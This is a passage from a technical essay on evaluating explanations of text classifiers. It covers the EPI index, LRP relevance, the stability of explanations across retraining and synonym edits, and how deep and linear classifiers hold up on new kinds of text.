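$$d_i=\sum_t g_{t,i}\,u_{t,i}^2.$$

The squares are never negative, so the signs in the vector come from the slopes, which depend on the readout weights of the predicted class. In the word-level form, the embeddings keep their own signs. This difference could partly explain why the element-wise form scores higher. It can't be the full explanation, because sensitivity analysis also scores higher in that form, even though its squared slopes are never negative.

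An attribution method could get a high EPI even if its explanations contained no information about which words mattered. Suppose a method numbers the classes from 1 to 20. When the classifier predicts class 7 for a post, the method finds a word whose embedding has a positive seventh number and assigns the whole score to that number. If the score is positive, this satisfies conservation and gives a vector that, after scaling, has a one in seventh place and zeros elsewhere. All posts with the same prediction therefore have identical vectors. With enough neighbours, the outside classifier would give each of them the most common true topic in that group, so the EPI would be close to the classifier's accuracy of 0.80.

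Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a similar trick, which highlights the first words of a text if the prediction is positive and the next few if it is negative. They warn that genuine explanations can also leak the model's output if an evaluation uses them at test time, as the EPI does. In their own evaluation, they train a second model to imitate the first with the help of explanations, then test it on new texts without them. After training on 1,000 film reviews, the second model matched the first model's predictions on 91.5% of new reviews when trained without explanations, 93.9% when trained with explanations based on attention, and only 82.8% when trained with the trick.

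The accuracies in the table fit the suspicion that the EPI largely recovers predictions. The element-wise index ranks the three networks in the same order as their accuracy, and it is higher than their accuracy by a nearly constant amount, 0.0057 to 0.0066. The linear model's index is 0.0032 below its accuracy. Removing the 25 nearly empty posts can explain at most 0.0027 of the networks' excess, even if the networks had misclassified all 25. Another likely cause is that the neighbours have their true labels. If a network often mistakes posts about Windows for posts about graphics, neighbours with the right label can correct some of these errors.

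The best values of $K$ are also consistent with this. Vectors that don't depend on a trained topic classifier did best with a single neighbour, which may often have been a reply quoting the same post. The relevance-based vectors did best with 6 to 17 neighbours, as expected if posts with the same prediction lie close together.

Arras and colleagues avoided a more serious mistake by explaining the predicted class instead of the true one. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) proves that if an attribution method is given the true class, the highest-scoring features can predict that class better than the complete input does. This cannot happen on average with the predicted class, but the explanation can still make that class look more likely than it is by leaving out evidence against it.

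A control would show how much of the EPI comes from the predictions. One could classify posts from the predicted class alone, or shuffle the relevances among the words of each post before building the vectors. Arras and colleagues report neither control. Selbæk and Hammer, who rebuild a model's predictions from its explanations, include both kinds in their tests on tabular data. They also describe a flawed construction in which the individual attributions cancel out, leaving only the model's predictions for nearby cases. The EPI is less flawed, because moving relevance from one word to another changes the vector.

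A more recent measure, introduced by Rawal, Fu and colleagues in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025), keeps the relevance scores out of the vectors. It takes the few features that an explanation ranks highest, finds neighbours using only the original values of those features, and tests how well the neighbours predict the model's output. Because all cases are compared on the same features, an explanation can't encode the prediction in its scores. The measure rated the correct explanation above the misleading one in all ten tests with models built to deceive attribution methods. It is designed for tables with a limited number of features, so it would need changes to work with text, where most words are absent from any one post.

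Predicting the model's output is also a better test of an explanation than predicting the true topic. If a classifier wrongly assigns a medical post to the space group, a faithful explanation will emphasise the words that suggested space, and the post's vector will probably land among the space posts. The EPI counts this as a failure of the explanation, although the classifier made the error.

### Two vector spaces and one set of posts

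The outside classifier is the same for both models, but it measures distances in different spaces. Two medical posts that share no words can still be close together in the embedding space, while in the linear model's space their vectors don't overlap, whatever the relevances of their words.

The embedding space isn't simply easier, though, because without relevance, rarity-weighted word counts do much better than rarity-weighted embeddings. Relevance adds 0.0386 to the linear model's baseline and 0.1260 to the best network's. The larger gain could mean that the network's relevances are more informative, or that its lower baseline left more room for improvement. The preprint's claim that the outside classifier compares models "unbiasedly and objectively" is therefore too strong, as is the journal version's "in an unbiased manner".

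A fairer comparison would build both models' document vectors in the same space. The linear model also assigns each word a relevance, so one could multiply each word's embedding by its relevance and sum the results, as in the word-level form. Both models' vectors would then have 300 dimensions, and any difference would come from the relevances. Arras and colleagues don't report such vectors. Using several outside classifiers would also help. Xiong and colleagues did this for a similar convolutional network, classifying relevance-weighted document vectors with nearest neighbours, an SVM, a decision tree and a random forest.

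The comparison uses a single collection and a single training run per network, and the ten random splits don't make up for this. Each split divides the same 7,507 posts and uses the same trained classifiers. The reported standard deviations of 0.004 to 0.006 therefore show how much the result depends on which posts serve as neighbours, but not how much it would change with a retrained network or another collection. Selbæk and Hammer average their repeated splits into one value per dataset before testing for significance, because repeats on the same data are not independent, and by that standard the newsgroup comparison is a single observation.

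### What the index measures

The EPI measures how well a post's neighbours reveal its topic after a classifier has weighted the post's words in favour of the class it predicts. The index is most informative when only the attribution method changes and the classifier and formula stay the same. For example, with the two-word network, element-wise LRP scores 0.8076 and sensitivity analysis scores 0.7993. Both sets of vectors are based on the same predictions and lie in the same space, so LRP's small lead has fewer possible causes than it would if the classifier or formula had also changed. Arras and colleagues suggest that the vectors may also be useful for search and visualisation.

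The index doesn't measure robustness, because the procedure never retrains a classifier, edits a text or brings in a new kind of document. The only shift in the data is that the classifiers were trained on older posts, and the procedure reduces its effect by using labelled neighbours from the same period as the posts being classified.

The index also does not measure the quality of the network's internal representation, because the document vectors consist of input embeddings weighted by relevance, and the 800 filter results influence those weights. Applying the nearest-neighbours method to the 800 values themselves would test the representation directly. Arras and colleagues did not do this and left the analysis of relevance in hidden layers to future work.

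## Whether explanations survive retraining and small edits

Premise 4 is that the network's preference for topic words is stable. Arras and colleagues did not test this, so the evidence has to come from other text classifiers, most of them transformers.

### Why retraining leaves a linear model unchanged

Training a linear SVM for one class means finding the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

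$$\lVert w\rVert^2+C\sum_k\max\bigl(0,\ 1-y_k(\langle w,x_k\rangle+b)\bigr).$$

Here $x_k$ is a training document, and $y_k$ is 1 if the document belongs to the class and −1 if it doesn't. The first term penalises large weights, the sum penalises errors, and $C$ sets the balance between them.

Suppose two different lists of weights, $w$ and $v$, both reached the lowest possible total. Consider their average. Its penalty for errors is at most the average of the two error penalties, because each term in the sum is convex (its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points). Its penalty for large weights is strictly smaller than the average of the other two:

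$$\Bigl\lVert\frac{w+v}{2}\Bigr\rVert^2=\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2}{2}-\frac{\lVert w-v\rVert^2}{4}.$$

If two different lists of weights were both the best, their average would beat them both, which is a contradiction. So there is only one best list, and a training program that runs to the end finds it from any starting point. The constant can sometimes take a range of values, but it adds the same amount to every word of a document.

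This argument depends on the penalty on squared weights. Suppose two words always occur together and the classifier needs their weights to add up to 2. Without a penalty, weights of 2 and 0 are as good as 0 and 2. The penalty makes weights of 1 and 1 the best choice, because their squares add up to 2 instead of 4.

The solution is unique only for a given set of training data. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports fitting a ridge regression, a linear model with the same kind of penalty, to 75 features on different samples of 2,000 prompts. The general direction of the weights was similar in each sample, but any two samples shared only two to four of their five most important features. A linear model's word list can therefore change with new data, even though retraining on the old data reproduces it exactly.

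Retraining a network is not guaranteed to produce the same model, because the training objective has many low points and the random seed influences which one training reaches. Some of the resulting differences don't affect word relevance. For example, two newsgroup networks with the same 800 filters in a different order would give every word the same relevance. But two equally accurate networks can also have different filters.

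### Two hundred copies of a news classifier

Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, measured how much explanations depend on the random seed used to train CamemBERT, a French transformer with 110 million parameters. They trained it with 200 different seeds to tell news from opinion, using 8,000 articles from the website of the Belgian broadcaster RTBF. The resulting models classified between 93.1% and 96.6% of 1,000 test articles correctly. The 100 most accurate scored between 95.4% and 96.6%, a difference too small to be statistically significant, so their accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over another.

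They then explained two short news texts, each with 100 such copies. They randomly split each text's 100 explanations into two groups of fifty, correlated the relevances of one group with those of the other, and repeated this 10,000 times. The correlation was 0.15 for one text and 0.42 for the other, where identical explanations would give 1 and unrelated ones 0. Using only the fifty most accurate copies raised these values slightly, to 0.18 and 0.47.

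Readers can also see the differences. All the copies shown classified one news article correctly, but two gave most relevance to punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while a third emphasised the political actors, with words such as "gouvernement" and "partis". Retraining therefore changed the kind of word that got relevance, which the newsgroup comparison depends on.

For contrast, Bogaert and colleagues trained a logistic regression, another linear model, on 19 linguistic features such as the proportions of adjectives, numbers, first-person pronouns and quotation marks. It reached 88.9% and gave identical explanations every time. Its inputs are measurements of the whole article rather than counts of individual words, so it is not a bag-of-words model. Two of the features, vocabulary richness and average word length, cannot be traced to particular words.

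This study also uses a different variant of LRP from the one used on the newsgroups. This variant follows relevance through the attention layers and gives each word a value between 0 and 1, so it can't mark a word as evidence against a class.

The researchers also used the unstable explanations to improve the stable model. For each of ten copies of CamemBERT, they averaged each word's relevance over the test articles, and they kept the words that ranked in the top hundred in at least five copies. This left at least fifty words per class, including days of the week and verbs of quotation for news, and "désastre" and "bref" ("in short") for opinion. They derived nine more features from these lists by hand and tested the models on 1,000 articles from another Belgian newspaper, *Le Soir*.

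| Model | RTBF | *Le Soir* |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 19 features | 88.9% | 76.8% |
| The same with nine features from CamemBERT's explanations | 89.6% | 80.6% |
| Best CamemBERT copy | 96.6% | 90.5% |

The nine features made a significant difference on *Le Soir* but not on RTBF. Word lists averaged over many texts and several copies therefore contain information that is useful elsewhere, although the explanation of a single text varies greatly. This is mildly encouraging for the newsgroup lists, which also draw on many posts, but they come from one network and rank each word by its single highest relevance.

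### Which explanations are stable

Later studies by the same group use a simpler measure of stability. For $m$ copies of a model and one text, it is the average correlation between each copy's explanation $a_s$ and the mean of all the others, $\bar a_{-s}$:

$$\frac1m\sum_{s=1}^{m}\operatorname{corr}(a_s,\bar a_{-s}).$$

Its values aren't directly comparable with the 0.15 and 0.42 above, because a mean is less noisy than a single explanation. If any two explanations have a correlation of $r$, each one's correlation with the mean of many others is about $\sqrt r$, so the two French texts would get roughly 0.39 and 0.65 on the new scale.

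Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025), in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, point out two limits of the measure. It doesn't change if one copy's relevances are all higher by the same amount, and it may hide groups of copies that agree only among themselves. The second limit can be serious. If half the copies give all the relevance in a ten-word sentence to the third word and the other half give it all to the eighth, the measure is still 0.67, even though the two halves have no relevant word in common.

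Loncour and colleagues used this measure to examine which properties of a task make explanations vary. In their "John" and "James" sentences, described earlier, shuffling the words slightly lowered the near-perfect stability. Stability dropped more, to about 0.7, for the class marked only by the absence of "John". LRP can only give relevance to words in the text, and here the deciding word is missing. In the copies, the relevance fell on other words instead, most often near the beginning, the end or the replaced word.

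The type of task had the largest effect. Explanations were more stable for a model that sorted abstracts into astrophysics and number theory (99.8% accuracy) than for the news and opinion model (about 96%). Loncour and colleagues suggest this is because the two fields have more distinctive vocabularies, although the abstracts also differed from the news and opinion texts in length and language. If they are right, explanations of newsgroup classifiers may be fairly stable, since space and medicine also have distinctive vocabularies.

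The stability of explanations also depends on which part of the model is trained. When Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert kept CamemBERT's pre-trained layers fixed and trained only the layers on top, the explanations became much more stable. In one 51-word text, the seven most relevant words for each of the 100 copies all came from the same ten words. When they trained the whole model, most of the 51 words were among the top seven for at least one copy. The newsgroup network falls between these two cases, because its embeddings were fixed but its filters started from random values.

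People don't always agree on explanations either. In *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) asked 42 French speakers to classify short newspaper excerpts and highlight the words that led to their choice. The researchers compared the highlights for ten excerpts with LRP explanations from 100 copies of CamemBERT. The copies agreed more on news (stability between 0.6 and 0.8) than on opinion (between 0.4 and 0.5), whereas people agreed more on opinion. The researchers conclude that the models' explanations are generally no more variable than people's. But when they kept only the most relevant word of each explanation, which is the part that a list of top words from one network depends on, agreement fell much further among the copies than among the people.

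The excerpts were also easy, since an earlier group of 26 readers had classified them all unanimously. 57 of the 100 copies classified one opinion piece as news, although every reader had recognised it as opinion. Copies with the same overall accuracy can therefore differ in their predictions for individual texts, as well as in the reasons for those predictions.

Some results are more favourable. Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, trained BERT twice on each of four sentiment datasets, and the two models' LRP relevances had correlations of 0.79 to 0.89. Agreement was highest for short film-review sentences and lowest for long restaurant reviews. They also found that the relevances of shared words correlated strongly between datasets, which is the nearest thing to a test on other collections. However, they trained only two models per dataset and did not check that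 the two were equally accurate. Their LRP used the rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately, and they discarded the sign of the relevances, so two models that disagree about whether "slick" is praise or criticism could still appear to agree.

### Two randomisation tests

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, tested four attribution methods, not including LRP, on four transformers and four datasets. In the first test, they compared two trained models that differed only in the starting weights of the layers above the pre-trained part. They used only the texts for which both models made the same prediction, which were 88 to 98% of the total.

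In the second test, they replaced the weights in a trained model's top layers with random ones and did not retrain them. They call this model untrained, but it keeps the pre-trained transformer underneath. Its accuracy was only 1 to 3% on biographies of people in 28 professions.

The table shows how much the most relevant quarter of the words in a text overlapped between two models, measured by the Jaccard index and averaged over the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

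| Attribution method | Two trained models | Trained model and model with random top layers |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the slope vector | 68% | 69% |
| The same, averaged over noisy copies of the input | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

An index of 68% means that the lists share about four fifths of their words. Random lists would have an index of about 14%, so the agreement between trained models is far above chance, though far from perfect. The right-hand column shows that, for the first three methods, a trained model's list matched that of a model with untrained top layers about as closely as that of its trained counterpart. These explanations must largely reflect the pre-trained layers, which the models share. Only SHAP clearly separated the two cases.

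Averages hide large differences between texts. Two models rated a film-review sentence about "a deftly wrought suspense yarn" as positive, but their top words had only "at" and "yarn" in common. The first model's top words also included "substance", "coloring" and "movie", while the second's also included "heart" and "suspense".

Zafar and colleagues also deleted words in order of relevance until the prediction changed. On film-review sentences, BERT with random top layers changed its prediction after losing 26% of the words in SHAP's order, compared with 49% in random order. They count this as a failure because they think an explanation of an untrained model should find no relevant words. That seems too strict, since a model with random top layers still computes a score from the words, and a relevance method is supposed to find the words that influence that score most. The result does show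 that a good deletion curve is not evidence that a model has learned anything sensible.

They suggest that redundancy is one cause of the differences between trained models. If five words in a review praise the film, a model can classify it correctly using any one of them.

### Synonyms that change the explanation

In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) kept the model fixed and edited the text. Their program looks for synonyms that change a text's explanation as much as possible while the predicted class stays the same. It first masks each word in turn to measure how much the explanation changes, then starts with the word that had the largest effect. For each word, it tries up to fifteen synonyms of the same part of speech, rejects any that change the prediction, and keeps the one that moves the explanation furthest from the original.

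They ran it on five datasets and six types of model, from a convolutional network on ready-made word embeddings to transformers. In all of them, it greatly reduced the correlation between the old and new explanations, far more than random synonyms did. For the two gradient-based methods, slopes and integrated gradients, no type of model was clearly more resistant than the others. In one news item about Romania, a few replacements lowered the correlation to −0.07, while the model's confidence in the right class fell from 0.99 to 0.97.

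Ivankay and colleagues also tested an attack that needs no access to the model under attack. They collected the most frequent replacements, such as "decent" for "good" and "cinematographic" for "movie", and applied them to new texts as a fixed list. This also lowered the correlations, though less than a tailored attack did.

They call the edits imperceptible, but a person would notice two of their own examples. In the item about Romania, the program replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton", which changes the facts, and in a film review it turned "friday-night excitement" into "friday-night arousal".

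LRP's rules for max-pooling suggest how an attack like that of Ivankay and colleagues, who did not attack LRP, could work on the newsgroup network. Suppose a one-word filter with a readout weight of 1.5 gives 2.00 for "symptoms" and 1.99 for "disease" in the same post. LRP assigns 3.00 to "symptoms" and nothing to "disease". If an editor replaces "symptoms" with a word for which the filter gives 1.98, the score hardly changes, but all of the filter's relevance moves to "disease", which now gets 2.985.

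A bag-of-words linear model cannot react this way. Replacing one word removes that word's term from the score and adds another. Rescaling the document to length 1 multiplies the other words' contributions by a common factor, so their ranking stays the same. However, if the training posts contained "doctor" but never "physician", replacing the first with the second removes the word's contribution completely, whereas word embeddings would probably preserve much of it.

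An edit can also change what the model does. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, criticise earlier tests on images for including cases where the prediction changed, which confuses a fragile explanation with a sensitive model. Ivankay and colleagues avoid this mistake. But as the "symptoms" and "disease" example shows, a model can keep its prediction and still base it on a different word, and then the explanation should change.

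### Different evidence or a noisy method

Explanations may vary because equally accurate models really use different words, or because the attribution method reacts to differences between the models that don't affect their decisions.

The first cause is sometimes unavoidable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated. If two features carry nearly the same information, there are equally good models that rank them in opposite orders. A faithful ranking must therefore change between these models, which makes it unstable. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it gives up completeness and reports a tie. Words about the same topic are correlated in this way, because posts that contain "symptoms" often contain "treatment" too.

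To obtain such ties, Caraker and colleagues average the importance scores of at least 25 retrained models. The average is stable, but it describes the group and may not fit any single model, so it helps little in explaining a decision by one particular classifier.

The experiments of Loncour and colleagues give some support to each cause. With "John" and "James", only one word in each sentence could matter, and the explanations barely varied, so this form of LRP doesn't add much noise of its own when the evidence is a single word. When the absence of "John" marked the class, every copy had to rely on that absence, but the explanations still differed. They differed because the method couldn't assign relevance to a missing word, not because the copies used different evidence.

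The choice of method also affects which models appear stable. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* compares three networks that classify chest X-rays almost perfectly. InceptionV3 was the most stable under one attribution method, and DenseNet201 was the most stable under another. This suggests that the variation does not come only from the models.

For the French news classifier, Bogaert and colleagues leave the cause open. They suggest that single-word scores may be too simple for a model that uses many kinds of features. To help find the cause, one could take pairs of copies, delete the words that the first copy's explanation ranks highest, and measure how far both copies' scores fall. If the first copy's score falls much further, the two copies rely on different words. If both fall equally, the difference between their explanations is mostly noise.

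### Stable explanations of the wrong words

A stable explanation can still point to a bad reason. The linear newsgroup model would give "henry" high relevance for the space group after every retraining, because the best weights for those posts include a large one for that name. The logistic regression, whose explanations are perfectly reproducible, was 12.1 percentage points less accurate on *Le Soir* than on RTBF, while the best CamemBERT copy was 6.1 points less accurate. The CamemBERT figures make the network look somewhat better than it is, since they come from the best of many copies, but they give no sign that stable explanations go with better accuracy on another newspaper.

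An attribution method can also be stable without being faithful. Wu and Ong tested a method that traces relevance through the attention weights alone. Its scores correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 between the two training runs, not far below LRP's. But when they deleted words in the order the method ranked them, accuracy fell barely faster than when they deleted words at random.

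## Whether deep text classifiers hold up better on new kinds of text

Premise 5 is that better word relevance goes with higher accuracy on new kinds of text. A separate question is whether deep classifiers are more accurate than linear ones on such text. Researchers can test this without explaining the models' predictions, by training both types of model on one kind of text and measuring their accuracy on another.

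### Measuring robustness to shift

The most direct measure is accuracy on the new texts, and someone choosing a classifier for those texts needs little else. Another common measure is the drop in accuracy from the original test set to the new one.

Effective robustness compares a model with what its original score predicts. Models that do better on the original test usually also do better on new texts, so researchers fit a line through the results of many models and measure how far one model lies above it:

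$$\rho=a_{\text{new}}-\beta(a_{\text{orig}}).$$

Here $a_{\text{orig}}$ and $a_{\text{new}}$ are the model's accuracies on the original and new data, and $\beta$ is the fitted line. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) applies this measure to text, using a line fitted to fully fine-tuned models.

These measures can rank two models differently. Suppose the line is $\beta(a)=30+0.5a$.

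| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original test | 80 | 92 |
| Accuracy on new texts | 72 | 80 |
| Drop | 8 | 12 |
| Accuracy predicted by the line | 70 | 76 |
| Effective robustness | +2 | +4 |

Accuracy drops less for model A, but model B is more accurate on the new texts and exceeds its predicted accuracy by more. A classifier that guesses at random has no drop, so a small drop means little by itself.

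The drop also depends on how difficult the new texts are. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, therefore also measure the target drop, which compares a model's score on the new kind of text with the score of a model of the same type trained on that kind of text. If a model scores 90 on its own domain and 75 on another, the ordinary drop is 15. If a model trained on the other domain scores only 80 there, the target drop is 5. Across more than 14,000 combinations of model and domain shift, they found that a large ordinary drop often meant that the new domain was harder even for models trained on it.

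### Thirteen models on film and restaurant reviews

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, tested thirteen models on seven datasets. The models included a bag-of-words model, convolutional networks, LSTMs and pretrained transformers. In one experiment, they trained the models to tell positive from negative film reviews using SST, which consists of short excerpts by professional critics, and then tested them on full-length amateur reviews from IMDb. They also trained the models on IMDb and tested them on SST. Each cell in the middle columns gives the accuracy on the original test set and then on the new one.

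| Model | Trained on SST | Trained on IMDb | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 80.6 → 73.9 | 85.9 → 78.3 | 7.2 |
| Averaged word2vec | 81.4 → 76.4 | 84.8 → 68.5 | 10.7 |
| Convolutional, word2vec | 85.3 → 81.0 | 91.0 → 83.0 | 6.2 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 87.5 → 78.0 | 89.9 → 63.7 | 17.9 |
| BERT Base | 91.9 → 87.5 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 4.3 |
| BERT Large | 93.6 → 88.3 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 4.8 |
| RoBERTa | 95.6 → 92.8 | 94.3 → 91.0 | 3.1 |

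The transformers were the most accurate on new texts and had the smallest average drops. The other networks had no consistent advantage. The LSTM trained on IMDb was 4 points better than the bag-of-words model on the original test but almost 15 points worse on SST.

The convolutional network on word2vec embeddings is the model most similar to the newsgroup network. It outperformed the bag-of-words model by about 5 points on each original test and by 7.1 and 4.7 points on the new texts, so most of its advantage on the new texts was already present on the original tests.

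Using the target drop changes how the models compare on single shifts. SST is difficult for bag-of-words models even when they train on it. For the shift from IMDb to SST, the bag-of-words model and the convolutional network both have a target drop of 2.3, while RoBERTa's is 4.6. For the shift from SST to IMDb, the bag-of-words model's target drop is 12.0 and RoBERTa's is 1.5. The average over both directions is the same for either kind of drop, so this choice doesn't affect the last column of the table.

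Deep networks look more robust on restaurant reviews, where models trained on one cuisine classified reviews of another. On average across all twelve pairs of cuisines, the bag-of-words model lost 2.5 points and the averaged word2vec model lost 2.4. The convolutional network and the LSTM, which used the same embeddings, lost less than 1 point, about as little as BERT and RoBERTa. Pretrained embeddings can't explain this difference, since the averaged word2vec model used them too. But a change of cuisine is a mild shift, and the LSTM's good result did not carry over to film reviews.

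Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether film-review classifiers become less confident on other kinds of text, including posts from 20 Newsgroups. They set the confidence threshold to flag 95% of the posts, then measured the share of film reviews that it also flagged. This false-alarm rate was 100% for the bag-of-words model, 61% for the convolutional network on word2vec and 22% for RoBERTa.

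### Reviews edited to reverse their sentiment

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of IMDb reviews with as few changes as possible. One worker changed the description of a scene from "worst ever" to "wildest ever" and the rating from 3 stars to 8. The rest of the review, including the plot and genre, stayed the same.

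Five models were trained on 3,400 unedited reviews. The SVM and naive Bayes used weighted word counts; naive Bayes derives a word's weight from its frequency in each class. One LSTM learned its embeddings from the reviews alone, and another received word vectors from ELMo, a recurrent network pretrained on other text. The table shows accuracy on original and edited reviews and on three other collections.

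| Model | Original | Edited | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 85.1 | 54.3 | 74.7 | 61.2 | 81.8 |
| Naive Bayes | 82.4 | 48.2 | 66.9 | 64.6 | 77.5 |
| LSTM | 80.4 | 59.6 | 65.9 | 55.3 | 78.0 |
| LSTM with ELMo | 82.4 | 61.1 | 79.1 | 69.5 | 82.0 |
| BERT | 90.2 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 |

On edited reviews the SVM did little better than guessing. Its most heavily weighted words included "romantic" and "horror", which the workers who edited the reviews left unchanged because neither word expresses an opinion. The LSTM without pretraining did slightly better on these reviews but was less accurate than the SVM on all three other collections. An LSTM with ELMo's vectors was more accurate than the SVM on all three, though only barely on Yelp, but it was still less accurate than the SVM on the original test.

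When Kaushik and colleagues replaced half of the linear SVM's training reviews with edited ones, its accuracy on edited reviews rose from 54.3% to 87.3%. On Yelp, it reached 87.6%, higher than BERT trained only on unedited reviews but lower than BERT trained on the mixed set, which reached 89.4%.

BERT is much less accurate on edited text in at least one task, natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. BERT trained on 500,000 such pairs scored 90.4% on ordinary pairs, but 54.3% on pairs in which workers had rewritten the first sentence to change the right answer.

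### One hundred copies of BERT

Models with the same architecture can perform very differently on new data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the readout and the order of the training examples. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI pairs.

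They then tested the copies on HANS, a dataset designed to expose models that rely on shared words to judge whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" contains every word of "The lawyer visited the doctor" but doesn't imply it. On such pairs, where the words overlap but the first sentence doesn't imply the second, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, while guessing would give 50%. When the sentences differed only by swapping subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, averaging 19%.

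*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the strategy of the copies that failed as "akin to bag-of-words". A deep pretrained network can therefore learn to ignore word order, much like a bag-of-words model.

Hendrycks and colleagues and Kaushik and colleagues report one score per model and test, so some of the smaller differences in their tables may be luck. HANS's examples are deliberately difficult, and Calderon and colleagues found that such challenge sets overestimate how badly models cope with natural shifts.

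### Classifiers in 2025 and 2026

In recent comparisons, fine-tuned transformers still lose a lot of accuracy on new text. Faraji, Molavi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification*, sorted exam questions by the kind of thinking they require, from remembering to creating. They trained two classifiers, BERT and an SVM that uses weighted word counts, on each of five datasets and tested them on the other four. They also had GPT-5, a large language model, classify the questions without any examples. The scores are F1 averaged over the datasets, where F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of predictions that are right.

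| Model | Same dataset | Other datasets | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| BERT | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5, no examples | – | 0.74 | – |

BERT has a larger drop than the SVM but still scores higher on other datasets, beating it in 15 of 20 cases. Four of the five exceptions, including one tie, occurred when the models were trained on the smallest dataset, which had only about 100 training questions. After training on it, BERT averaged 0.38 on the other datasets and the SVM averaged 0.50.

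GPT-5 did not match BERT on the dataset BERT was trained on, but it was far ahead of both models on the others. The table shows no drop for GPT-5 because it wasn't trained for the task on any of these datasets. Its pretraining data may still have included the questions, since all five datasets appeared between 2012 and 2024.

Large language models are more sensitive to new kinds of text when a user has adapted them to one kind. In *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina put labelled examples from one subject, such as travel, into the prompt and tested the model on another, such as history. Accuracy fell significantly, and models like GPT-4 had the same kind of gap as BERT. The effect is smaller for sentiment. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 95.2 with examples from the same domain and 94.7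 with examples from another, while the best fine-tuned model fell from 95.5 to 91.7.

Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *What Transfers Under Source Shift?*, compared ways of adapting language models to sort companies' climate disclosures into four topics. Fine-tuning on passages from corporate reports raised the score by 14.1 points on other report passages but by only 3.7 points on short disclosure examples from another source. Adding the most similar labelled reports to the prompt raised the score by 8.0 points on the reports and 0.5 on the new source. Written definitions of the topics helped more on the new source than on the reports, presumably because they describe the topics rather than the reports' style.

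More training data doesn't necessarily make a classifier as accurate on new kinds of text as on familiar ones. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned RoBERTa matches specialised detectors on their own benchmarks, but on unseen domains, at a practical threshold, it labels most human writing as machine-generated. Training on several benchmarks together helped, but accuracy on a new one remained far below the original level. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) reports similar results for political-leaning classifiers.

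Neither of these results shows that a linear model would do better. In *Where are the Hidden Gems?* (2026), a study of detecting discussions of software design, transformers also performed noticeably worse on other domains but still beat traditional classifiers there.

### Linear models as a baseline

On ordinary test data, a linear model can outperform a deep network. In *Linear Classifier*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared linear SVMs with BERT on six collections of legal documents. On opinions of the US Supreme Court, their best SVM had an F1 score of 78.9, while BERT had 67.1. On two collections of human-rights cases, the SVM beat an ordinary run of BERT by more than 6 points.

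Part of the reason is that BERT processes only the first 512 word pieces of a document. When long documents were split into segments and the results combined, as in an earlier benchmark, BERT overtook the SVM on both sets of human-rights cases, but it still scored only 68.3 on the Supreme Court opinions. Training an SVM took two seconds to 51 minutes on an ordinary processor. BERT took three to 44 hours on four graphics processors, including the search for good settings.

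Lin and colleagues call linear methods "efficient and robust baselines", but they mean that these methods give dependable results with little tuning. They tested the models on each collection's own test set, not on documents from another source.

The same caution applies to *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, which reports scores on the kind of document its models had trained on. Its SVM scored 86.95, slightly above RoBERTa's 86.51 and below BERT's 89.33. The fake-news audit discussed at the start is better evidence for linear models, because its transformer's score fell more than twice as much as the linear model's when the topics changed.

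Simple models may also cope better with a different problem, mistakes in the training labels. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, flipped 30% of the labels in two sets of film reviews. The accuracy of a model that adds up word2vec embeddings fell from 80.8% to 80.5%, whereas RoBERTa's fell from 94.9% to 88.7%. RoBERTa was still 8 points more accurate, so again the model with the smaller drop was not the more accurate one. The bag-of-words model, which is also simple, fell much further, from 85.6% to 64.7%.

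### Depth, pretraining and size

BERT differs from a linear model trained on word counts in depth, pretraining and size, so comparing the two can't show which of these differences matters, though other comparisons come closer to doing so.

Adding layers alone doesn't reliably make a classifier more robust. The effect of depth is easiest to see in networks without pretrained layers. These networks held up well on restaurant reviews, but the LSTMs did badly on film reviews and in the tests by Kaushik and colleagues.

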